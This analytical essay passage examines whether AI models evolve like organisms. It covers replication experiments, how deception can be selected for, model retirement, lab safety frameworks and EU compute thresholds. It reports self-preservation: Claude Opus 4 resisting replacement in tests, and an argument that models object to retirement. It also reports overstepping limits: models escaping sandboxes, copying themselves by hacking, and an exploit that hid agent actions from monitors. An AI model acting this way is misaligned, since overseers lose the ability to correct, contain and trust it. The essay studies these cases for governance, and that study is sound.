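The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute that step in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but regard these as a bare minimum. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework to compare evolving populations on several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Wild populations typically have accurate but imperfect copying and a steady supply of small variations.

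AI development differs from these typical cases. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they often make large changes in one step. Useful ideas also pass between companies, so a new model inherits from many sources. Bacteria exchange genes too, as Boudry and Friederich note, so inheriting from many sources doesn't by itself rule out natural selection. Foresight matters more to their argument, because it lets people choose traits for reasons other than how well those traits spread.

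They compare this to domestication. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry defines domestication by control over reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them mate, and feral if they escape and regain their autonomy. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. Dog breeders have long killed dogs that attack people, or at least kept them from breeding, and this intense selection made dogs gentler. If customers, companies and regulators want obedient AI, even a ruthless market could have the same effect.

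Boudry and Friederich qualify this reassurance. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domesticated organisms can go feral, although domestication can leave them less able to thrive in the wild.

### Breeders and ecosystems

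In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, whereas in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

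The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital ecosystem that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Programs that copied themselves competed for memory and processing time, and Ray set no other goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighboring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then new parasites appeared that exploited the first ones. None of these programs was intelligent. Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that both sides of the dispute think the debate about AI risk concentrates too much on human-level intelligence.

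Müller and colleagues also doubt that AI breeders would stay in control. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what gives people control over cows. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help organisms escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The institute therefore calls for human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

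The proposals in *Evolvable AI* follow from this comparison with biology. Müller and colleagues want systems to need human approval before deploying or hosting themselves. They also want regulators to treat model variants as genetic material, with records of where adapters and merges come from and a review of each. Routine testing would make deception a disadvantage, so that selection works against it.

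The paper has good reason to single out adapters and merges, which preserve useful changes and let people recombine them. A digital lineage can also pass on what it learned during its "lifetime", which living things mostly can't, so it doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations. But the paper is more cautious about the present than its warnings suggest. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper rates catastrophe as less likely in the breeder scenario and acknowledges that open-ended self-improvement is still confined to sandboxes (closed test environments).

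### Is a crowd of breeders still a breeder?

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think the process looks more like ecology than husbandry, because anyone can copy and alter a model once a company publishes its weights. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking.

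Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that domestication has usually been decentralized. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced today's crops and breeds. Having many breeders with different aims should also make it less likely that all lineages end up equally selfish. A criminal who selects models for hacking is a breeder with bad intentions, and those intentions cause the harm, as they do when a tobacco company designs cigarettes to be addictive.

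Boudry is right that this is not blind selection, but people can select for a trait without wanting it. If users keep returning to the chatbot they most enjoy, and its developer bases the next version on it, flattery can spread without the users or the developer asking for it. Boudry's own example of unconscious breeding allows for this. Human choice therefore guarantees less about the outcome than the word "domesticated" suggests, though a developer who notices the problem can still reverse it.

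Boudry has the better case on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying agents that Müller and colleagues cite as a step toward an ecosystem. Human designers chose the two sets of programming tasks on which success largely determines which agents leave offspring. The designers can also stop the experiment in which the agents run.

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's objections with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong because tests of complex AI are inevitably "phenotypic", meaning they examine behavior and can miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing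 any genetics.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modeled what selection by an imperfect test could do. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value, which can be good or bad for the world. Models that score well contribute more to the next generation. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

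¼ − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

With no correlation, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25 percent to about 35 percent, because harmful beliefs that scored well spread as easily as good ones. With perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained. In a more complex version, deception fell significantly without a loss in test performance only when Eicher combined better evaluators, changing tests and mutation, which represents changes such as fine-tuning. The beliefs are pairs of numbers, so the simulation can't show how common deception is in real models, but it does illustrate how a breeder who selects only for good scores can increase a harmful trait.

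The two sides also disagree about whether deception could help a model spread. Müller and colleagues expect it to give AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry replies that a deployed language model has nothing at stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is true if the developer ignores what happens after release, but less clearly true of Cursor's Composer, whose next checkpoint depends partly on how users respond to the current one. If users reward a misleading answer, training can make such answers more common, even if the model has no interests of its own.

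They disagree less about policy. Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits people forgo, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. If some did escape, he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

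### Thresholds and lineage records

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to regulate by unless someone can tell which of them a given system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances on its own
- whether its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later instances
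- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- what selects among the variations, for example benchmarks, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computing or robots

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories, adapters, merges and the models that score outputs during training. Rana and Singh say regulators should ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is.

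The list is useful because it separates abilities that warnings about AI evolution often treat as one. For example, an agent that can start instances but can't pass on changes differs from a model that many people fine-tune but that can't launch itself. The thresholds are less developed. Rana and Singh call for measurable ones, but their examples are mostly prohibitions and safeguards, such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment and the ability to revoke an agent's authorization. They don't say how much variation or how many generations would make a system evolvable enough to need these measures.

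Rana and Singh's lineage records would cover more than weights. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. Records of adapters and merges would help with a different problem, the unreliable parent labels on Hugging Face.

### Five modes of reproduction

Hintze offers the most direct evidence on what language models can pass on when they reproduce. He distinguishes five modes, which correspond to the three forms as follows:

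| Hintze's mode | Form | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | Running copy | All the weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Train a new model from a "genome" | Successor | The text of a program | Sampling errors in the text | Selection improves it; unselected parts drift |
| Use the weights as the genome | Variant | The weights, with random changes | A program that the weights produce | Dies out, freezes or stalls |
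| Teach a new model | Successor | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Sampling errors | The program passes on almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copy and fine-tune | Variant | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | Not tested |

The second mode shows that successors can evolve by natural selection, at least when they are tiny. Hintze started with a network of about 27,000 weights that wrote out the program for training its child. Only 5.5 percent of its offspring received an exact copy of the program. He then let a population of 100 such models compete. Each had the same computing budget to divide between its own training and producing offspring, and he drew the next generation at random from all the offspring.

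After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each disabled two settings at once by deleting a line break in the program. One made the network wider and the other raised its learning rate, so later models memorized the program better. Models that copied themselves well left more working descendants, without anyone choosing the changes or scoring the models on accuracy.

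The outcome depended heavily on how Hintze set up the competition. In an earlier run, he picked parents by how little they trained. A mutant that hardly trained took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its children couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Replication speed was a poor measure of fitness because it didn't account for whether the offspring worked.

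These models did little except reproduce, so they are weak evidence about large successors. The teaching experiment came closer to real models, but the child lost much of its parent's knowledge, and Hintze thinks a population of good copies is too expensive for now.

### Why exact copies cannot evolve

Suppose a model copies its weight file to a thousand machines. Some copies may leave more copies than others, because they run on faster chips or happen to escape notice. But they all have the same weights, so the successful ones pass on the same weights as the rest, and the model doesn't change however many generations pass. Boudry and Friederich say the same of most computer viruses, which reproduce at different rates but don't mutate, and class them as a marginal case of natural selection.

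Accidental errors are unlikely to change this. Software can compare a copied file with the original and discard the copy if they differ, so copying can be practically perfect. In living things, selection generally lowers mutation rates because most mutations with any effect are harmful, but chance and the time and energy that accurate copying takes keep the rates above zero.

This limits how far the comparison with antibiotics applies. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the survivors differ from those that died and pass the difference on. If a security team deletes most copies of an unchanging model, the surviving copies are no harder to delete than the rest. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite two papers in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other machines. Such copies could spread and do damage without evolving. Müller and colleagues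 say that the copying is not yet a consequence of evolution but could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

To evolve by natural selection, the copies would need a source of heritable differences. Some differences could come from notes and instructions that an agent passes on when it copies itself. Differences in the weights would have to come from fine-tuning, merging or some other alteration, and each altered model would then be a variant.

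### What happened when the weights could mutate

Hintze tested the simplest such alteration, random changes to a model's weights. Each model was a tiny network with 10,761 weights. When prompted, it wrote out a text of about 2,000 characters, most of which was a program. The program copied the model's weights into a new file, changing a few at random. The new file was the child, which wrote out its own version of the text in turn.

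The text also contained instructions for playing a simple game, in which a player has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The game has 80 rounds. If a model's program worked and its instructions handled *c* rounds correctly, its fitness was

1.2*ᶜ*

One more correct round therefore gave a model 20 percent more expected offspring. If the program didn't work, fitness was zero.

Hintze used four mutation rates and ran 100 populations of 100 models at each rate for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so a child had about one changed weight on average. At the lowest rate, about one child in 31 should have had any changed weights.

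The ancestor handled 50 percent of the rounds correctly. Working descendants improved to between 57 and 60 percent on average and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. About 70 percent of the text was program code, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the model's ability to reproduce, and these mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

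Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because each independently evolved a mutation that led its models to write a comment sign in the middle of the line that altered the weights. Computers ignore whatever follows a comment sign, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. Models with this mutation took over because none of their children were broken, and from then on every child was an exact copy. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

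Random mutation can work if it doesn't change the copying program. In another experiment, Hintze followed a lineage of successors whose training program varied only the game instructions, and the lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. This suggests that the populations with mutating weights failed because the same random changes affected both the game and the means of reproduction, not because the game was too hard.

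Hintze concludes that a lineage of self-copying models is unlikely to evolve through random changes to its weights. The experiment is less relevant to the variants people make today. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so it is much less destructive than random mutation. The copying machinery is also separate from the weights, so a server copies a badly fine-tuned model as accurately as a good one. Ordinary variants therefore avoid the breakdown Hintze observed, but they do so by relying on servers and training software that people control.

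An AI system could in principle get the same protection by using standard programs for copying and fine-tuning. Hintze calls this fifth mode "Lamarckian self-modification", after the idea that organisms pass on what they acquire during life. The child would inherit a body of training text along with the weights, and changes to the text would supply the variation. Hintze has not tested this mode and knows of no one who has. It is the closest of the five to how capable models reproduce today, so this is the largest gap in the evidence.

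### Copying two variants at different rates

Copying doesn't create variants, but it can change how common they are. Suppose that 90 of 100 running copies belong to variant A and 10 to variant B. In each round, every copy of A leaves one copy and every copy of B leaves two. If *p* is B's share before a round, its share afterwards is

*p*′ = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

| Round | Copies of A | Copies of B | A's share | B's share |
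|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 52.9% | 47.1% |

After a fourth round, B would have 64 percent. The shares are the same if A's copies double while B's quadruple, because they depend only on the ratio of B's copies to A's. They also stay the same if the hardware can hold only 100 copies and the operator has to shut some down. After three rounds, about 53 of the 100 would belong to A and 47 to B.

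This is selection in the ordinary biological sense, because B becomes more common by leaving more offspring. But neither variant's weights have changed after the third round. B's share will approach 100 percent, and then the change will stop. Evolution can continue only if someone or something makes a new variant, and it matters whether that variant derives from A or from B.

### Does the most-copied variant become a parent?

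Mutations can occur in any bacterial cell, so if two types mutate equally often and one makes up 47 percent of the cells, about 47 percent of new mutants will descend from it. The number of running copies of an AI model has no such automatic effect on how many new variants descend from it, because a developer fine-tunes one saved file, which is just as usable whether the model has no running copies or a million. If the developer prefers model A, it can be the only parent even when model B has nearly the whole market.

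Dalla Riva shows mathematically that competition between language model lineages favors better predictions, but only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. In practice, three things could link a variant's popularity to its chance of becoming a parent.

Revenue is the least direct. A variant with more users can earn more money for training, but its developer may spend that money on improving a different variant or training a successor with a new design. Revenue therefore selects among companies and their training recipes more than among particular sets of weights. This fits Hendrycks' broad idea of heredity well, although few companies can afford to train a leading successor.

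User data creates a closer link. Cursor trains Composer on its customers' sessions, so a widely used checkpoint helps produce the data for its own descendants. But most of the change comes from training, which adjusts one model directly rather than choosing among many. If a company ran several variants at once and continued only the one that users liked best, selection would play a larger part. In either case, the company decides what counts as a good session.

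The developer's choice of a base model is the most direct link. Cursor, for example, could have built Composer on an open model other than Kimi K2.5. Popularity probably affects such choices, since a widely used model tends to have more software and advice available and more close relatives to merge with. The Hugging Face study didn't test whether the most-copied models have the most descendants.

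A person makes each of these choices or sets the rule for making them, which is what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication. Automation could gradually weaken this control. In Sakana AI's search for good merges, for example, people chose only the original models and the tests. If they also stopped reviewing the tests, the process would move closer to an ecosystem.

### Which form each argument depends on

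Hendrycks' argument draws on all three forms. The rapid evolution he describes comes from copying and quick edits, while his point about companies inheriting designs from each other mainly concerns successors. The agents in the example about breaking the law could be running copies of a single model if they differ only in their instructions. The argument is most convincing for successors and for variants that companies develop in competition, where commercial pressure can favor traits that nobody wanted. However, successors take far too long to train for the millions or billions of generations that Hendrycks imagines in a human lifetime.

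Boudry and Friederich's case is strongest for successors. Their points about foresight and large designed changes fit a company planning a new model much better than a hobbyist merging models made by strangers. To cover variants, Boudry also has to argue that selection by many breeders is still breeding. That holds as long as people decide which variants to keep, but it gives less assurance about traits they can't see or don't test for.

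Rana and Singh's proposal depends least on the distinction between the three forms, because they count prompts and memories as heritable along with weights. It could therefore apply to a lineage of agents that all use running copies of one model.

Müller and colleagues rely mainly on variants, which is why they want controls on adapters and merges. But their reply to Boudry uses self-copying as evidence that the threat is close. For an ecosystem of weights to evolve, a system would have to obtain machines for its copies and also change the weights in ways that later copies inherit. The AI Village agents did most of the work of fine-tuning a model, but people gave them the task and the access. Neither that exercise nor the self-copying experiments showed a lineage that both obtained machines and passed on changes to its weights over many generations without human help.

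## Who decides today that a copy, a variant or a successor is made?

A company's leaders decide to train a successor, and a developer or customer decides to fine-tune a variant, but nobody makes a separate decision to start each running copy in most cases. Instead, people decide which models to offer, how many chips each model gets and how much a customer can use. When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them makes most of these decisions.

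### Copies of a closed model

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets others use it only through a service. The first decision about such a model is whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff test each new frontier model before release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top management can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

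This review covers the model and how OpenAI offers it, but not the number of copies. The framework's examples of changes that can require a new assessment include allowing customers to fine-tune a model and publishing its weights, but not an increase from 10,000 streams to a million.

The developer then divides its chips among its models. Cloud companies supply many of those chips, and some also run the models for their own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on the services they operate. A company that did not train a model can therefore help decide how long copies of it keep running.

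Customers start streams by sending requests, within the limits of their plan. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a record of Anthropic's prices in August 2026, lists a Pro plan at $20 a month and a Max plan that starts at $100 and allows 5 or 20 times as much usage. Enterprise customers pay for what they use. The Pro and Max limits apply to total usage, so a customer can use the same allowance on one long stream or many short ones.

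Software makes the remaining decisions. If a programmer's agent launches four others and the extra traffic triggers automatic scaling, the programmer has approved a task, an engineer has approved the scaling rule, and the company's leaders have approved the release. None of them has approved the four extra streams or the newly loaded set of weights.

Developers also run many copies for their own research. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped its sandbox in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then decided for each workload whether it could resume. This is closer to individual approval, but one workload can contain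 many streams.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Software checks every token that its more capable models produce in training and tests involving tools, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the inference it covers. At this scale, reviewing the few copies that behave suspiciously is much easier for people than approving each copy in advance.

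### Ending copies and keeping the weights

A customer can end a single stream, and an operator can unload a set of weights. A developer can end all public use of a closed model by retiring it, after which its servers reject requests for that model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helped pass on the "awakened" persona, on November 30, 2026.

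The main reason for retiring models is capacity. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models. Releasing a successor can therefore lead a developer to shut down the running copies of its predecessor.

Users can delay a model's retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 was released, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time (OpenAI, 2026). It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. OpenAI plans to end that access on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice, although its general policy promises at least six months for generally available models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

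Governments can intervene too. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Claude Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*).

A company can retire a model without deleting its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its documentation still included this commitment in December 2026, along with the hope of making past models available to the public again. A retired model can therefore have no running copies for years and then run again unchanged if someone allocates chips to it.

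Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to software developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do this for other models.

The preservation commitment doesn't cover experimental variants that saw little use, and outsiders have no obvious way to check that the files still exist. Still, it was unusual. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi reported seeing nothing comparable from other AI companies. OpenAI defines a shut-down model only as one that no longer accepts requests through its standard service, which leaves open what happens to the weights.

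Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without committing to act on them. Opus 3 asked for a way to keep sharing its thoughts, and the company gave it a blog. Anthropic conducts these interviews partly for safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and sometimes misbehaved to prevent this when it had no other options.

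Anthropic decides whether to retire its Claude models, whatever preferences they may have. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models strongly object to their own retirement and that newer ones object less, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation to how companies treat them. Both claims depend heavily on models' self-reports, and Anthropic warns that interview context can bias these.

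### Variants of a closed model

Only someone with access to a model's weights can alter them, so the developer makes most variants of a closed model. Outside customers can make one only through a fine-tuning service. They supply examples, and the developer's software trains the variant and runs it on the developer's servers. The customer decides to make the variant, but the developer decides which models can be fine-tuned and keeps the resulting weights.

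OpenAI, whose service the persona researchers used, is closing it to the public in stages:

- Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model can't start.
- Since July 2, organizations also need to have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can't create new variants either.

Existing variants will keep running only until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that date is January 14, 2027, so a variant made just before the final deadline would last little more than a week. The customer can keep the training examples and use them to fine-tune another company's model, but the result will be a variant of a different parent.

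The change applies to the self-serve platform and doesn't rule out private agreements with large customers. OpenAI again makes the decision for everyone else.

OpenAI mostly applies its safety checks to the fine-tuning service, not to each variant. Under its Preparedness Framework, offering fine-tuning for an existing model can require a new assessment. But if the parent model is below the framework's "High" capability level, its fine-tuned, distilled or compressed descendants ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

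This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on thousands of small changes, but a rule based on gains in capability could miss a variant whose refusals have weakened.

### Distillation without the owner's consent

Outsiders can also use a closed model through distillation, which means training their own model on enough of its output. They can do this without the closed model's weights or a fine-tuning service. The closed model's owner decides who gets an account, but the new model's developer makes every other decision, including whether to ask the owner for permission.

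The amount of text required is small for a commercial service. DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset for R1 had about 4.3 billion tokens, which 500 streams could produce in a day at 100 tokens per second each. If this traffic were spread over many accounts, it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use by a company running a few hundred agents.

To prevent distillation, a model's owner has to recognize a pattern across many requests, each of which may look harmless. The owner can limit each account's usage, withhold the model's probabilities or close suspicious accounts. Usage limits and withheld probabilities also inconvenience honest customers, and closing an account doesn't recover text the server has already sent.

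Distillation is also hard to prove afterwards. A student that writes like another company's model may have learned from that model's text on the public internet, without anyone at the student's developer choosing to distill it. Records that link particular accounts to the developer and show many systematic requests are much stronger evidence than a similar style. Normally only the teacher's owner has those records, so outsiders have to take much of any accusation on trust.

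### Open weights

The original developer of an open-weight model makes one decisive choice, to publish the weights. OpenAI's framework treats this as a significant change that can require a new assessment, and says testers should account for outsiders' ability to fine-tune the model. This caution is justified because the developer can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, even if it removes the file from the download page.

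Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has the file can decide to run it, fine-tune it, merge it with another model or use its outputs to train one. They need chips and sometimes data, but don't have to notify the developer. Moonshot made Composer 2 possible by publishing Kimi K2.5, but Cursor decided to make it. If someone who has the file offers the model to customers, the same chain of decisions follows as for a closed model, with that person or company in the developer's place.

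The license is the main remaining limit. It can forbid certain uses or set conditions for passing on altered versions. The license changes on Hugging Face suggest that some developers ignore such terms. A license works best against an identifiable company with customers and assets, and does little to stop an anonymous user who runs the file privately.

Retirement also works differently, because every other operator could keep running Kimi K2.5 if Moonshot stopped offering it. The copies would all stop running only when every operator had shut down its own, and the weights would still exist as long as one person kept the file.

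### Successors and safety frameworks

A company's leaders get involved in deciding whether to train a leading successor, but not whether to run a fine-tuning job, because training a successor takes many more chips away from other uses. Researchers can propose a design, and AI systems can do part of the work, but management allocates the computing power.

Leading developers have written safety frameworks that restrict these choices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* distinguishes commitments to halt a model's deployment from commitments to halt its development, and only the latter can stop a successor from being made. Both apply if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are ready.

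OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs tighter security during development. If it reaches "High" for weapons or cyberattacks, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches "High" for cyberattacks also needs protection against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use.

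When a model reaches "Critical", safeguards have to be in place during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. This also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach "Critical", so it could in principle delay a training run before it begins. No condition depends on the size of the training run.

OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds are most relevant to successors. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it then needs only tighter security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, which would mean a new generation about every four weeks. If OpenAI relied on the pace of progress, it could produce several successors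 before the threshold took effect.

The framework sets no separate threshold for a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. It lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research subject for which a threshold might later be added.

The "Critical" level had its first real test on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached it for cyberattacks. On August 18, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The announcement did not mention a halt to pre-training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating on September 1, and the company has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

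A second pause followed that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1.

OpenAI gave up valuable training time, which is good evidence that such policies can affect decisions. But the company itself judged whether Astra had crossed the line, wrote the standard for continuing and decided when it had met that standard. Outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

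Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied to both development and release. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause both if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

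Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The policy now provides for Risk Reports, which the company publishes with some redactions and aims to submit to independent reviewers. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers make a bad decision easier to detect, but they do not allow the Trust to veto a training run.

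Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the previous version expanded oversight of internal deployments, so the framework covers more than public release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the stricter security standard but criticizes the new governance section as thin and the framework for relying on internal judgment.

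Competitors' choices affect all of these decisions. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. It has also called for common rules under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how to pass the check.

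The table sets out these decisions as they stood in December 2026, leaving aside the powers of governments.

| What is made | Who makes it possible | Who or what starts it | Who can end its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a closed model | The developer, through release and capacity, and cloud companies | A customer, an agent or a scaling program | The customer for one stream, the developer or cloud company for all copies on its service |
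| Variant of a closed model | The developer | The developer, or a customer with access to fine-tuning | The developer, often by retiring the parent |
| Copy of an open-weight model | The developer, once, by publishing | Anyone with the file and enough chips | Each operator, for its own copies |
| Variant of an open-weight model | The developer, once, by publishing, within the terms of the license | Anyone with the file, enough chips and usually some data | Each operator, for its own copies |
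| Model distilled without consent | The teacher's owner, unintentionally, by selling access | The student's developer | The student's developer, unless it publishes the weights |
| Successor | The company's leaders, under a safety framework they can revise | Staff, with computing power that the leaders allocate | The company's leaders, unless they publish the weights |

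## Which of the three forms do laws reach?

AI laws mainly apply to newly trained successors. The European Union, California and New York all decide which models to regulate largely by the computing power used to train them. Usually only training from scratch uses enough to meet their thresholds, and most fine-tuned variants stay far below them. Laws affect running copies mainly when a model is released, although the US government showed in June 2026 that it can also stop public use of a model already on the market.

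### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its "provider" and has to document it, among other duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, which include loss of control over it. The provider also has to assess and reduce those risks.

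Training DeepSeek-V3, the model in the cost comparison, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 33 times the first threshold and a third of the second. V3 is therefore a general-purpose model but is not presumed to pose systemic risk, although the Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP as systemic-risk models.

### The one-third rule

Someone who changes another company's model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use the amount of compute used for the change as a rough test. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than one third of the original model's training compute.

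For V3, the threshold is

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning V3 on 10 million tokens takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. A modifier would have to train V3 on about 5 trillion tokens to cross it.

Even large improvements can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 was a great improvement on V3 but took only about a nineteenth as many chip-hours, so an outsider who had made the same variant would have used about a sixth of the threshold amount. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a variant differs from its parent. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could presumably still treat such a variant as a new model.

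If Cursor really used nearly six times as much computing power for Composer 2.5 as Moonshot used for Kimi, it used 17 times the threshold amount. Cursor would then be the provider of a new model in the EU, even though Composer 2.5's weights descend from Kimi.

Modifiers often don't know how much computing power was used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for those who can't estimate it: one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and one third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Secrecy can therefore make the rule stricter. If nobody could estimate V3's training compute, the threshold for its modifiers would fall from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A variant as expensive as R1 would probably exceed that, but the small fine-tuning job would still fall short by a factor of 15,000.

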